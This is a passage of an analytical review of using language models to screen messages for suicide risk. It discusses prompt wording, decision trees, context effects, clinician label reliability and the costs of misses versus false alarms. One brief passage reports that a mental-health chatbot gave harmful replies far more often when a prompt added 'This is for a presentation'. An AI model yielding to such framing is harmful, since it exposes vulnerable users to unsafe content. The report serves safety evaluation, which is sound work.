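The second prompt still had some value as a filter. With the word list alone, the odds that an entry was flagged were 1.33 times as high for adolescents with a history of suicidal thoughts or behaviour as for those without. After the model filtered the entries, that ratio rose to 2.70. The filter misjudged many individual entries, but it removed enough jokes to make the flags a better indicator of an adolescent's history.

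### Expert rules and step-by-step reasoning

In January 2026, Dolan reported in *AI chatbots tend to overdiagnose mental health conditions* that chatbots assign too many psychiatric diagnoses unless they have expert rules to follow. *Integrating expert knowledge into large language models improves performance for psychiatric reasoning* (Sarma, Hanss and colleagues, 2026), the study behind the story, used case descriptions from a psychiatric teaching book to compare two ways of getting a diagnosis from GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o.

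The first approach was to ask the model for the diagnoses. The second used decision trees adapted from a handbook of psychiatric diagnosis. According to Dolan, the model answered a series of yes/no questions, such as whether a symptom had lasted for a certain time, and its answers determined the diagnosis. Much of the decision about how much evidence was enough was therefore built into the tree.

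With the direct question, GPT-4o found 76.7% of the correct diagnoses, but only 40.4% of the diagnoses it gave were correct. With the trees, it found 70.9%, and 65.3% of the diagnoses it gave were correct. For every 100 diagnoses it should have made, it gave roughly 77 correct and 113 incorrect ones with the direct question, and 71 correct and 38 incorrect ones with the trees. Losing six correct diagnoses to avoid 75 incorrect ones seems a good trade-off in a teaching exercise, but it might not be in suicide screening, where each of the six could be a person in danger. The drop in sensitivity was not statistically significant for GPT-4o in that comparison, but it was in four of the six experiments.

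A general request for restraint may achieve little. In a follow-up, *Simulated Reasoning and Self-Verification for Psychiatric Diagnosis in Generalist Large Language Models*, Sarma, Hanss and colleagues (2026) gave four newer models 106 cases with a total of 163 correct diagnoses. The prompt told the models not to include "any incorrect, inappropriate, or candidate diagnoses", but every model gave more than 163.

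The researchers then added a check in which they showed the model two of its own diagnoses at a time and asked whether the patient needed both or whether one explained the case better. This question is about how the two conditions relate and doesn't mention caution.

| Model | Direct question: right / wrong | After the check: right / wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 124 / 133 | 121 / 79 |
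| GPT-4.1 | 125 / 108 | 120 / 72 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (reasons first) | 127 / 86 | 121 / 67 |
| o3-pro (reasons first) | 135 / 48 | 126 / 40 |

For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the check removed 54 wrong diagnoses and only three correct ones. For o3-pro, it removed eight wrong diagnoses and nine correct ones. A specific question seems to help most when the model has made many careless errors. A check that can only remove diagnoses cannot recover a missed one. Choosing a better model reduced both missed diagnoses and wrong ones: before any check, o3-pro found ten more correct diagnoses than GPT-4.1 and gave 60 fewer wrong ones.

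The two models that reason before answering were also the more precise ones, so asking any model to think step by step might help a screener. Krishnan and colleagues tried this with Claude Haiku 4.5. They prompted the model to assess, before giving its letter, whether the post was about its writer or someone else, whether any suicidal thoughts were passive or active, whether there was a plan, access to means or urgency, and whether there was evidence of an attempt.

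| Text | Answer format | Correct | Macro F1 | Weighted kappa | High-risk F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 516 Reddit posts | Letter only | 59.1% | 0.562 | 0.696 | 0.836 |
| 516 Reddit posts | Step by step | 45.0% | 0.435 | 0.468 | 0.710 |
| 405 written statements | Letter only | 72.1% | 0.671 | 0.878 | 0.879 |
| 405 written statements | Step by step | 76.5% | 0.685 | 0.830 | 0.852 |

On the Reddit posts, every measure got worse with the step-by-step prompt. Flagging every post would have given a high-risk F1 of 0.787, but the prompt's F1 was only 0.710, so the model must have missed at least 50 of the 335 high-risk posts. So the decline can't be only because the four questions made the model flag too many posts.

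With reasoning, the model got 18 more of the short statements right, which Krishnan and colleagues count as a success. The benefit for screening is less clear. The letter-only prompt produced 113 errors, nearly all of them off by a single level. Reasoning reduced the errors to 95, but their combined distance from the right answer was almost the same, so the average error was larger. High-risk F1 also fell slightly, which means the model got a little worse at deciding whom to flag.

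Krishnan and colleagues suggest that reasoning helps a model interpret a short statement with one clear signal, but leads it away from the definitions when the text is a long, rambling story. The teaching cases fit this idea fairly well because they were written to contain the relevant facts and little else. But o3-pro and Gemini 2.5 Pro learned to reason in training, whereas Claude Haiku 4.5 was following a list of questions in a prompt, and that difference could matter as much as the kind of text.

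LLMs don't always over-report symptoms. *Benchmarking large language models against practicing clinicians on psychopathological assessment* compared ten LLMs with 108 early-career clinicians on 100 symptoms in three simulated interviews. Results were best when the prompt included written definitions of the symptoms. The clinicians tended to infer symptoms that an expert panel had not found, while the models more often answered "not assessable" (19.4% of the symptoms that a transcript could reveal, compared with 11.4% for the clinicians). Some of this difference arises because the models read transcripts while the clinicians watched recordings. The permitted answers may also explain some of it, because a model can express doubt more easily when it may answer "not assessable" than when it must list diagnoses.

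### The same instruction with different context

Adding a fact to a message can move the threshold as far as an instruction can. One of the clearest cases comes from an older model, a version of GPT-4 released in late 2023. *Large Language Models Versus Expert Clinicians in Crisis Prediction* (Lee, Mohebbi and colleagues, 2024) used short descriptions that patients wrote when they joined an online mental-health service. GPT-4 and six senior clinicians predicted from each description whether the patient would report suicidal thoughts with a plan. Their predictions were checked against the patients' own questionnaires, in which 140 patients reported a plan on joining and 200 never reported suicidal thoughts.

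The researchers then added one sentence to each description, either "I have attempted suicide before" or "I have never attempted suicide before", and left the rest of the prompt unchanged. The clinicians received the same information.

| | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, description only | 62% | 71% |
| GPT-4, with attempt history | 84% | 51% |
| Clinicians' average, description only | 53% | 82% |
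| Clinicians' average, with attempt history | 59% | 86% |

The paper's abstract gives GPT-4's sensitivity with the history as 59%, but its results table shows that the model caught 117 of 140 patients, or 84%. Adding the history reduced misses from 53 to 23 but raised false alarms from 59 to 98. Calculated discrimination (d') rose from about 0.85 to 1.0, a difference that chance could easily produce, while the criterion (c) fell from 0.1 to −0.5. The history therefore affected GPT-4 much as a hypersensitive prompt would, whereas clinicians used it to reduce both misses and false alarms.

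Only 14 of the 200 patients without suicidal thoughts had attempted suicide in the past, so the sentence reporting an attempt can account for at most 14 of the 39 extra false alarms. The other 25 or more must have come from patients whose added sentence said that they had never attempted suicide, a fact clinicians would find mildly reassuring. GPT-4 apparently reacted more to the mention of suicide than to what the sentence said about it. An operator who adds a patient's record to a screening prompt could get the same effect from a line such as "no history of self-harm".

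Irrelevant context can also suppress a warning. In January 2026, two days after OpenAI launched its health service, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues tested it for *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (2026). One invented patient was a 27-year-old who had had suicidal thoughts for weeks, had a method in mind and was asking for help. They entered the case 16 times with only the symptoms and history, and 16 times with added normal results from routine blood tests, which have no bearing on whether someone is suicidal.

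ChatGPT Health showed a banner with a crisis line in all 16 replies when the blood test results were left out, and in none when they were included. Yet it gave the same urgency rating every time, advising the patient to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. The test results seem to have affected whatever triggers the banner but not the rating, so anyone who checked only the ratings would have missed the change.

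The 16 replies are all to versions of one patient, with changes to details such as race, sex and access to care, so they are weak evidence of how often this happens. When Ramaswamy and colleagues added five more suicidal patients, again with and without test results, the banner appeared for only four of the 14 versions. It appeared more reliably for a patient with no method in mind than for patients who had one, even though having a method signals greater danger.

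In the same study, adding medical findings cut the share of minor illnesses that ChatGPT Health rated too urgent from 66% to 5%. In emergencies, the share rated not urgent enough rose from 47% to 56%, though this could be chance because there were only two emergency scenarios. Reassuring findings may make a model less likely to escalate in general, whether or not they are relevant.

An operator can also supply context by warning the model that a user may be distressed. In *Can Large Language Models Identify Implicit Suicidal Ideation?*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2025) used an LLM to help write 1,308 messages meant to express suicidal thinking indirectly. Eight models replied to each message under two system prompts. The first said only that the model was an AI assistant. The second said that the person had been "expressing existential concerns about purpose, belonging, and meaning" and told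 the model to respond carefully. GPT-4 graded the replies.

The share of harmful replies fell in seven of the eight models. In GPT-4o mini, for example, it fell from 7.8% to 2.0%. But the share that GPT-4 judged appropriate also fell in six of the eight. DeepSeek-R1 had the largest drop, from 61% to 34%, although few of its replies had been harmful to begin with. To count as appropriate, a reply had to go beyond general reassurance and encourage the person to seek support. A model that became more guarded might avoid harmful replies and still fail to do that.

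The warning was an improvement only for the harmful replies, although Li and colleagues present it as an improvement in general. Their test has no messages from people who were not suicidal, so it can't show whether the warning would cause false alarms. The warning also mixed context with attitude, because it combined a fact about the user with an instruction to be careful.

A prompt can limit the influence of context by stating how it may be used. In *Human-in-the-Loop Suicide Risk Detection and Clinical Escalation*, a study of a mental-health chatbot called Sona, an LLM checked each finished conversation for signs of risk. It also received summaries of up to five earlier conversations, but its instructions allowed an alert only if the current conversation contained evidence of risk. Such a rule could prevent an old crisis from causing repeated false alarms. It might also cause a miss if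 someone who had described a plan last month now wrote only "I'm ready".

### Instructions that fade in long conversations

Most of these experiments used a single message or a short case. In a real chat, the screening instruction may come hundreds of messages before the message that matters. In the preregistered study *Conversational trajectory degrades large language model detection of suicidal ideation*, Kalinich, Luccarelli and colleagues (2026) tested what happens then. They inserted 400 clinician-checked statements, some with suicidal thinking and some without, at different points in five real psychotherapy transcripts and three artificial ones. Forty-nine LLMs and eight clinicians judged whether each statement expressed suicidal thinking.

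F1 fell in every model family as the number of preceding turns rose from 0 to 200. Larger and newer models did better but still declined. The clinicians' average F1 was 0.86 at both 0 and 200 turns, but eight of the nine proprietary models still scored higher than the clinicians after 200 turns.

Length was only part of the cause, because the content of the earlier conversation also mattered. When the researchers took 12 of the best models up to 1,500 turns, the largest fall came after adversarial content. The format of the earlier messages could matter too. In *Context presentation and native conversation structure in large language model responses*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out that a conversation pasted into one prompt differs from a live one in several ways, including the position of each message and whether the model's own replies are present. A screener that performs well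 on pasted transcripts may therefore perform differently inside a chatbot.

Repeating the instructions, without making them stricter, looser or more detailed, recovered most of the loss in the therapy transcripts. F1 rose by a median of 0.12, and the median model regained 89% of what it had lost. If a screener gets worse during long chats, its operator should probably try restating the existing prompt close to the message being screened before rewriting it. Repetition helped much less in the adversarial conversations, where F1 rose by 0.08 and the median recovery was 38%. F1 doesn't show whether misses or false alarms had increased.

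## How far can clinicians' labels serve as the yardstick?

Nearly every miss and false alarm in these experiments is a disagreement with the person who labelled the text. The psychiatrist who labelled the 516 Reddit posts saw only the posts, without an interview, a medical history or any information about what happened to the writers. Krishnan and colleagues acknowledge that a model that scores higher on their posts agrees more with that psychiatrist, "which is not the same as being more correct".

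### Labels and later harm

A screener could match clinicians perfectly and still miss most of the people who later harm themselves. *Development and validation of the Durham Risk Score* cites a 2019 meta-analysis by Woodford and colleagues, which put clinicians' sensitivity for predicting later self-harm at 31% and their specificity at 85%. A screener that copied those clinicians' judgments would have a sensitivity of 100% in a study that used the judgments as reference labels, yet it would miss 69% of the people who went on to self-harm. In *Clinical Prediction of Suicide and Undetermined Death*, a study of people who abused substances, suicidal ideation in case records had a similar sensitivity (36%) and specificity (84%) for suicide.

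This doesn't make outcomes a better yardstick. Those clinicians were predicting behaviour, while a labeller only decides whether a message expresses suicidal thinking, which it can do even if the writer never attempts suicide. If researchers scored a screener against outcomes, a flag that led to help and prevented an attempt would count as a false alarm.

### The clinician has a threshold too

A clinician who reads "I am tired of being alive" has to decide how much evidence is enough, just as the model does. In this invented example, two prompts screen the same 100 messages:

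| Messages | Number | Conservative prompt flags | Hypersensitive prompt flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active suicidal thoughts | 20 | 18 | 19 |
| Passive ideation | 20 | 4 | 18 |
| Ordinary distress | 60 | 1 | 9 |

A strict clinician labels only the active thoughts as suicidal. A more cautious one, who worries most about missing someone, includes passive ideation.

| Reference labels | Prompt | Misses | False alarms | Accuracy | F1 |
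|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict clinician | Conservative | 2 of 20 | 5 of 80 | 93% | 0.84 |
| Strict clinician | Hypersensitive | 1 of 20 | 27 of 80 | 72% | 0.58 |
| Cautious clinician | Conservative | 18 of 40 | 1 of 60 | 81% | 0.70 |
| Cautious clinician | Hypersensitive | 3 of 40 | 9 of 60 | 88% | 0.86 |

The hypersensitive prompt seems to flag too many messages when the model's answers are scored against the strict clinician's labels, but the same answers look accurate against the cautious clinician's. Even the ranking by d' reverses. The conservative prompt leads by 2.8 to 2.1 under the strict labels and trails by 2.3 to 2.5 under the cautious ones, though the second gap is too small to mean much with 100 messages. d' separates a shifted threshold from better discrimination only if the labels stay fixed.

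*Detecting suicidality among adolescent outpatients* provides a real example of how relabelling changes error counts. Treating clinicians judged whether 218 adolescents with a mood disorder were suicidal, and trained raters assessed the same adolescents with a structured diagnostic interview. With the interview as the reference, the study's counts give 30 misses among 62 suicidal adolescents and 23 false alarms among the other 156. When the researchers also counted thoughts of death as suicidal ideation, 20 more adolescents were classed as suicidal, and the same clinician judgments gave 42 misses and 15 false alarms.

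Under either definition, clinicians treating these patients missed about half of those the interview identified. Someone labelling a stranger's message has much less information about the person.

### How well clinicians agree

In the only independent check of the labels, two colleagues from the psychiatrist's hospital department rated 20 of the 516 posts using the written rubric, with no practice round. Weighted kappa between pairs of raters ranged from 0.938 to 0.957, and no two raters differed by more than one level.

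That is encouraging about the rubric, but 20 posts are too few to establish how reliable the labels are, and the other 496 labels come from one reader. A random sample of 20 would include only about two posts from the level that covers passive ideation, and about one sample in ten would include none. Each pair of raters disagreed on two or three posts, and exact agreement on 17 of 20 is compatible with a true agreement rate anywhere from 62% to 97%. Quadratic weighting also gives little weight to a one-level disagreement, even when it changes whether a post is flagged.

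Clinicians tend to agree least on borderline cases. Holley, Daly and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Generative Pretrained Transformer (GPT) models for suicide risk assessment*, asked five clinicians to sort 125 artificial journal entries into no, low, moderate or high risk. Fleiss' kappa, which measures agreement among several raters beyond chance, was 0.54 overall. It was 1.0 for the 21 entries on which the clinicians felt most confident and 0.12 for the 42 on which they felt least confident. The clinicians agreed on those 42 only slightly more often than chance would predict, and threshold wording probably matters most for entries like these. In an earlier experiment described in *Comparing structured versus unstructured suicide risk assessment*, psychotherapists and psychology students also agreed less about moderate risk than about low or high risk.

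Raters also agree unevenly on real crisis conversations. Thomas, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025), in *Large language model performance versus human expert ratings*, used 100 transcripts from krisenchat, a German text service for people up to age 25. Four counsellors from its suicide-prevention unit, all trained in psychology, rated each transcript for 16 risk factors, and a weighted sum of these ratings gave the risk level. The table shows their agreement as Krippendorff's alpha, which is read like kappa.

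| Risk level | Agreement among the four experts (95% interval) |
|---|---|
| Low | 0.91 (0.85–0.97) |
| Moderate | 0.67 (0.57–0.78) |
| High | 0.63 (0.51–0.74) |
| Very high | 0.76 (0.66–0.87) |

As Thomas and colleagues suggest, disagreement among experts limits, in principle, how well any model can match them. But it can't explain their study's worst result. The experts agreed fairly well about very high risk, yet the model, Mixtral-8x7B, caught at most 31% of those cases under any prompt.

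The rule for ties also affects the measured errors. A risk factor counted as present only if more than half of the four experts saw it, so a 2–2 split meant "absent". Hopelessness carries triple weight in the total score, and agreement about it was only 0.62. Suppose a transcript scores 7 (moderate risk) without hopelessness, and two experts see hopelessness in it. The tie rule keeps the score at 7, but those two experts would score it 10 (high risk). If a model agreed with them, its rating would count as a false alarm. The rule therefore tends to raise measured false alarms and lower measured misses, which favours a conservative prompt. Scoring the ties both ways would show how large this effect is.

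### Why agreement can be high or low

Two studies of chatbot replies, rather than users' messages, help explain why agreement varies so much. *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley, Belli and colleagues, 2026) tested VERA-MH, an automated evaluation of how chatbots respond to users who may be suicidal. Six clinicians at Spring Health, the company that develops VERA-MH, rated 90 simulated conversations, with three rating each one. Their agreement (alpha) was 0.77. GPT-4o, given the same rubric, reached 0.81 against the clinicians' majority view.

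A majority vote evens out individual quirks, so the second figure doesn't mean that GPT-4o was more reliable than a clinician. When Bentley and colleagues added the model as one more rater alongside the clinicians, alpha was 0.76, almost the same as without it. They also tried three other models as judges. Depending on the model, the judge caught 77% to 85% of the 106 cases in which the clinicians' majority saw a high potential for harm.

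VERA-MH gives little evidence about agreement on missed suicidal messages, because only 4 of the clinicians' 270 ratings for risk detection recorded a chatbot overlooking a sign of risk. Most of the serious faults the clinicians found, such as not asking whether the user was safe, came later in the conversation.

*Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026) found far less agreement. Three psychiatrists rated 360 chatbot replies on eight five-point scales. The intraclass correlation, roughly the share of the variation in ratings that reflects real differences between replies, ranged from 0.09 to 0.30. The psychiatrists disagreed more about replies on suicide and self-harm than about replies on most other topics.

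The disagreement also ran mostly in one direction, with one psychiatrist scoring higher than another in 52% of comparisons and lower in 15%. In interviews, the stricter psychiatrist expected a chatbot to state outright that it was an AI and not a professional, while the more lenient one was satisfied if it suggested professional help and didn't claim to be therapy.

The clinicians in the VERA-MH study worked for the same employer, trained together, received feedback between batches and used a form with 30 specific items. The form had already settled many of the questions on which Jafari and colleagues' psychiatrists differed. Detailed rules can therefore produce high agreement, but that agreement shows only that the raters are applying the same rules, which may still be wrong for a particular service.

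Adding raters doesn't remove a difference in thresholds. If three clinicians differ only in how strict they are, their majority vote reproduces the middle one's labels. In *Ask Before You Diagnose* (2026), two psychiatrists labelled clinical notes independently, and a senior psychiatrist settled their disagreements in a blinded review. This adjudication catches careless errors, but the senior psychiatrist's threshold decides the close cases. The psychiatrists could also mark a note as having too little information for a diagnosis, an option that would suit many single messages.

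Another fix is to keep every clinician's labels and report each prompt's errors against each clinician separately. If one prompt misses fewer cases and raises no more false alarms against every clinician, the choice of clinician doesn't affect which prompt is better. If the better prompt depends on the clinician, the operator has to decide what should count as suicidal before choosing a prompt.

### How the test messages shape the errors

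The psychiatrist who labelled the 516 posts also wrote the severity definitions and the main prompt. Both were written before any posts were labelled, so the prompt could not be fitted to the labels. But the labels, definitions and prompt all reflect one person's view of where passive ideation ends. This probably makes both misses and false alarms look rarer for that prompt than for a system built on other definitions, such as OpenAI's moderation tool. It should matter less when comparing the Gemini prompts, which shared the same clinical framing. Krishnan and colleagues say the most valuable addition would be a second clinical team that writes its own rubric and labels the posts independently.

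The lack of ordinary messages among the 516 posts mainly affects false alarms. Even the lowest level consists largely of posts by people who mention suicide without being at risk themselves. These are easy to flag by mistake, which could make the false-positive rate higher than in everyday chat. But the posts hardly test whether a prompt would flag plain sadness. A random sample of ordinary messages would fix this. Krishnan and colleagues are collecting one from general Reddit traffic and recording each post's chance of selection so that they can adjust the results to match the platform.

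Some researchers remove the borderline cases altogether:

- *SuiChat-CN* (2026) had 17 open models label 11,189 Chinese group-chat discussions and excluded the 36% on which fewer than two-thirds of them agreed.
- *Characterization of time-variant and time-invariant assessment of suicidality on Reddit using C-SSRS* dropped 52 of 500 users who had used at-risk language without expressing a wish to harm themselves. The researchers noted that these users would count as false positives if the labels treated them as suicidal.
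- The clinician who wrote single sentences for Krishnan and colleagues produced 450, of which the researchers left out the 45 that were ambiguous by design.

Leaving unclear cases out of the test makes both misses and false alarms look rarer. It also makes the results of different prompts look more alike, because unclear cases are the ones where a small change in threshold would reverse the model's answer. Researchers could keep these cases in the test and report their results separately.

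Artificial text can distort the results in either direction. In the VERA-MH study, an LLM played each user at a set level of suicide risk. Clinicians who read the conversations chose a different level in 59 of 208 ratings, and 53 of those were lower than intended. A researcher who used the intended levels as labels would therefore count some missed cases that clinicians would have rated as lower risk. Artificial messages may also be unusually clear, which would reduce both missed cases and false alarms. GPT-4o mini wrote the journal entries for Holley and colleagues and was also one of the five models that judged them, which may have made them easier for it to classify. Single sentences can also be too clear, since they leave out the long stories that make warnings hard to spot in real writing. Researchers can reduce these problems by having clinicians label the text without seeing its intended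 level, then repeating the test on real messages.

Deliberate selection changes the mix of positive messages in a test. Suppose a prompt catches 95% of messages about an immediate plan but only 50% of those with passive ideation. Its sensitivity is 77% if plans make up 60% of the positive messages, but 59% if they make up 20%, so a test with too many severe cases makes misses look rarer. Krishnan and colleagues also chose posts by how severe they seemed to a non-clinical reader, which may have favoured posts that were easy to classify and so reduced both misses and false alarms.

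Thomas and colleagues took 25 transcripts from each risk level, but transcript length differed between levels. The median user at very high risk had sent 370 messages, compared with 74 at low risk, so the model had more chances to find a warning sign in the very-high-risk transcripts. Random sampling, or reweighting by each message's chance of selection, would correct the mix of cases but not the difference in length, so researchers also need to compare conversations of similar length.

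Bias is hardest to detect when people express distress in ways the labeller doesn't recognise. If the clinician and the model both overlook a warning, or both mistake a group's ordinary slang for a threat, the study counts the model's answer as correct. Misses and false alarms can therefore both go unrecorded, and adding similar raters won't reveal them.

The available tests cover few groups. The 516 posts are all in English, and the VERA-MH study simulated only adults. The krisenchat sample included only female users, and the scale used to rate them was not designed for young people. Thomas and colleagues point out that LGBTQ+ young people attempt suicide two to three times as often as their peers, yet the study excluded gender-diverse users. Recruiting raters who know how a group talks and reporting errors for each group separately would address this.

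### The case for expert judgment

Bentley and colleagues argue that a valid safety benchmark has to match "the current clinical reference standard, that is, expert human clinicians". This seems largely right for screening, because a flag that its reviewer would dismiss wastes time, whatever later happens to the writer. Clinicians are also the ones who would have to respond, and no blood test or scan could replace their judgment. Disagreement among them doesn't make all labels arbitrary, since the clinicians in the journal-entry study agreed completely on the entries where they felt most confident.

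The argument is weaker for borderline messages, because clinicians don't all use the same threshold and a clinician with the patient present would ask another question before deciding. For these messages, an operator could ask clinicians "Would you want to follow this up?" instead of "Is this person suicidal?" The first question matches what a flag does, and clinicians can answer it without guessing at facts the message doesn't contain.

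## What do the error rates mean in use, and is wording the right control?

When few messages are suicidal, nearly every flag from a prompted screener is likely to be a false alarm. Changing the prompt's wording changes the number of false alarms, but if the operator can get a numerical score, setting a cut-off on it gives finer control.

Take 100,000 messages and assume that 500 of them (0.5%) are truly suicidal. The rates from the two-curve example give these results:

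| Prompt | Caught (of 500) | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | 346 | 6,600 | 5% |
| Neutral | 421 | 15,800 | 2.6% |
| Hypersensitive | 467 | 30,700 | 1.5% |

The hypersensitive prompt catches 121 more suicidal messages than the conservative one and raises about 24,000 more false alarms, or about 200 for each extra catch. In the test set of 200 suicidal and 800 other messages, the same change of prompt added about four false alarms per extra catch. Sensitivity and the false-positive rate both rise by 24 percentage points, so the number of added false alarms per extra catch equals the number of non-suicidal messages per suicidal one, which is 4 in the test set and 199 here.

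The assumed rate of 0.5% may be too high. OpenAI estimated that 0.05% of ChatGPT messages contain signs of suicidal thinking, and at that rate each extra case caught would come with about 2,000 false alarms.

Real prompts can also add more false alarms per extra catch than the invented ones. *Two-Stage Voting for Robust and Efficient Suicide Risk Detection on Social Media* tested GPT-5 on Reddit posts with an "ultra-sensitive" prompt that treated even questions about the meaning of life as warning signs. It caught nearly every post from r/SuicideWatch, but the published scores imply that it also flagged about 82% of posts from r/teenagers. The paper's "conservative" prompt, which also counted some indirect signs, caught 90% of the r/SuicideWatch posts and flagged about 15% of those from r/teenagers. If one message in 200 were suicidal, switching from the conservative prompt to the ultra-sensitive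 one would add about 1,300 false alarms for each extra suicidal message caught. The researchers labelled each post by its forum, without a clinician, so some of the flagged teenagers may have been suicidal.

### When is an extra catch worth 200 false alarms?

The answer depends on how much harm each error does. Let p be the share of messages that are suicidal, M the harm of a miss and F the harm of a false alarm. The average harm per message is then:

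expected cost = p × (1 − sensitivity) × M + (1 − p) × false-positive rate × F

The better prompt is the one with the lower expected cost. Switching from the conservative to the hypersensitive prompt lowers it if:

M / F > [(1 − p) / p] × (rise in false-positive rate / rise in sensitivity)

In the example, the right-hand side is 199 × (0.242 / 0.242) = 199, so the switch is worthwhile only if a miss is more than 199 times as bad as a false alarm. An operator can also choose the neutral prompt, flag nothing, or treat every message as flagged. Comparing all five options gives these ranges:

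| How many times as bad a miss is | Best choice |
|---|---|
| Under 19 | Flag nothing |
| 19 to 122 | Conservative prompt |
| 122 to 325 | Neutral prompt |
| 325 to 2,060 | Hypersensitive prompt |
| Over 2,060 | Treat every message as flagged |

M is the good that the response would have done if the screener had flagged the message. This is usually much less than the harm of a suicide, so M is easy to overestimate. Both M and F depend on what a flag triggers.

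Suppose a flag triggers a helpline link, the kind of referral that California's SB 243 requires. The link may lead someone who needs help to call, and it takes a few seconds of anyone else's time. It seems plausible that a missed case does hundreds of times as much harm as a false alarm here, which would favour the neutral or hypersensitive prompt. If an unneeded link did almost no harm, the operator would do best to show it to everyone all the time and wouldn't need a screener for that purpose.

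Human review takes more work. At an assumed two minutes per message, reading the flagged messages would take about 230 hours with the conservative prompt and 1,040 with the hypersensitive one. Each additional case the hypersensitive prompt caught would require nearly seven more hours of reading. Many services would consider that worthwhile to reach a suicidal person, if they had the staff.

If failing to make an automatic emergency call were ten times as bad as sending the police or an ambulance to someone who didn't need them, none of the three prompts would justify a call. The best cut-off would be about 2.5 on the example's scale, compared with 1.5 for the conservative prompt. That cut-off would catch only 155 of the 500 suicidal messages, and four in five calls would still be for someone who wasn't suicidal. An operator would need much better evidence than one message before calling.

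### The harms on each side

A missed case matters most when nobody else knows the person is at risk. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) describes a 29-year-old woman who, before her death, told the chatbot about her suicidal thoughts but did not tell her therapist, parents or best friend. For someone like her, a screener may be the only way another person finds out.

A correct flag helps a user only if the service acts on it. *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis* (Nix, 2026) reports on research that found chatbots are good at spotting distress but frequently fail to refer users to help. If a service fails at referral, making its prompt more sensitive will achieve little.

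False alarms do harm too. *Beyond Final-Token Classification* (2026), which describes a suicide-risk classifier for Reddit posts, warns that they can stigmatise users or trigger inappropriate action, and that posts may contain sarcasm, fiction or discussion of someone else. False alarms also discourage people from seeking help and tire reviewers, and they might lead a service to alert someone's emergency contacts needlessly, as Krishnan and colleagues point out.

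These are reasonable clinical arguments, but Krishnan and colleagues did not measure how many people stop disclosing or how much worse tired reviewers perform. In the example, the hypersensitive prompt catches 467 suicidal messages and the conservative one 346, so the advantage would disappear if 26% of the 467 were lost because suicidal people stopped writing openly or reviewers dismissed their flags. Some loss of attention seems likely, since only one in 67 flags from the hypersensitive prompt would be a suicidal message, compared with one in 20 from the conservative prompt.

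Frequent false alarms are easiest to justify when the response doesn't interrupt the person. The first version of *Beyond Simulations*, from January 2026, gives the example of a user who mentions a past suicide attempt but no current risk. The software can show a banner with crisis resources while the chatbot continues with whatever the user wanted to discuss. The researchers argue that false positives do much less harm here than in clinical care, where they can lead to an unnecessary hospital stay. They did not test this, and several of them work for the company that makes the chatbot.

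Even a gentle response can lose its effect if users see it too often. If errors were independent, the hypersensitive prompt would flag at least one message in 97% of ordinary ten-message conversations, and the conservative prompt in 50%. Errors probably cluster in the same conversations, which would lower both figures. But users will soon stop noticing a banner that appears in most chats. Showing it once per conversation, or screening the conversation as a whole, would reduce the problem.

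### An audit of 20,000 real conversations

The same paper reports one of the largest audits of a mental-health chatbot in real use. Slingshot AI audited its own chatbot, Ash, with researchers at Northwestern University and New York University. They randomly sampled 10,000 conversations from September 2025 and 10,000 from December. An LLM judge checked each one four times for suicidal thoughts or self-injury and flagged 800 in total.

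Ash's safety classifier had already detected a risk in 456 of the 800 conversations. Clinicians reviewed the rest and confirmed a risk in 80 that the classifier had missed. Ash itself had offered crisis resources in 77 of those 80. The other three concerned self-injury without suicidal intent.

Clinicians read only flagged conversations because failures are rare. With the hypothetical conservative prompt, there would be 154 misses among about 93,000 unflagged messages, so a reviewer would have to read about 600 to find one. But nobody sees the cases the judge overlooks, so the first version of the paper called its failure rate a lower bound.

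A revised version partly fills this gap. Clinicians read 600 of the 20,000 conversations, chosen at random, without knowing how the judge had rated them, and found a risk in six. The judge had flagged all six, along with five others, and Ash had offered crisis resources in every case. The researchers conclude that Ash fails in at most 0.5% of all conversations. But only about 1% of conversations involved any risk, and six successes out of six are compatible with Ash failing in up to 46% of those.

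The audit also gives some evidence that failure rates in tests differ from those in use. On test prompts about suicide and self-harm, Ash gave harmful replies 0.4% of the time, but 10% of the time when the prompt added "This is for a presentation." In real use, it failed to offer crisis resources in 3 of the 800 flagged conversations (0.38%). Those three failures are 0.015% of all conversations and 3.8% of the confirmed cases that the classifier had missed. Because the test counted harmful replies and the audit counted missing crisis resources, the figures can't show how much rates of the same kind of failure differ between tests and real use.

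There are good reasons, though, to expect error rates in real use to differ from those in tests. One user invented a code of shapes and colours for suicidal thoughts and levels of danger, which a test writer would be unlikely to think of. The classifier missed the messages, but Ash interpreted them correctly and offered help. Tests can also be harder than real use. OpenAI deliberately selects test conversations that are likely to go wrong and says the error rates don't represent normal traffic.

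### A cut-off chosen on labelled data

If the model's probabilities are available, an operator can keep one prompt and choose a numerical cut-off, as Wienholt and colleagues did with medical images. The operator should then test the cut-off on separate messages, because it tends to look better on the data used to choose it.

Their rule of maximising the sum of sensitivity and specificity makes a strong assumption about harm. Under the expected-cost rule, it is correct only if M / F, the harm of a miss relative to that of a false alarm, equals (1 − p) / p, where p is the rate of suicidal messages. If one message in 200 is suicidal, their rule assumes that a miss is 199 times as bad as a false alarm. An operator who disagrees should put their own values for M and F into the expected-cost rule, along with the rate of suicidal messages they expect in use.

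The labelled set also needs enough positive cases. Wienholt and colleagues had 234 chest X-rays for choosing cut-offs, but none showed a fracture, so they couldn't set a cut-off for fractures. A random sample of 1,000 messages might contain only five suicidal ones. Researchers can add more suicidal messages, as long as they use the real rate of such messages when they calculate expected costs.

A score is especially useful when staff time is limited, because it shows which messages to read first. Suppose a team can read only 2,000 of the 100,000 messages:

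| Messages the team reads | Suicidal messages found |
|---|---|
| The 2,000 with the highest scores | 230 |
| A random 2,000 of the conservative prompt's flags | 99 |
| A random 2,000 of the hypersensitive prompt's flags | 30 |

A more sensitive prompt makes this team less effective because the extra flags make the true cases harder to find. Making the prompt more sensitive without adding readers could therefore reduce the number of people who get help.

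### Is a purpose-built filter better?

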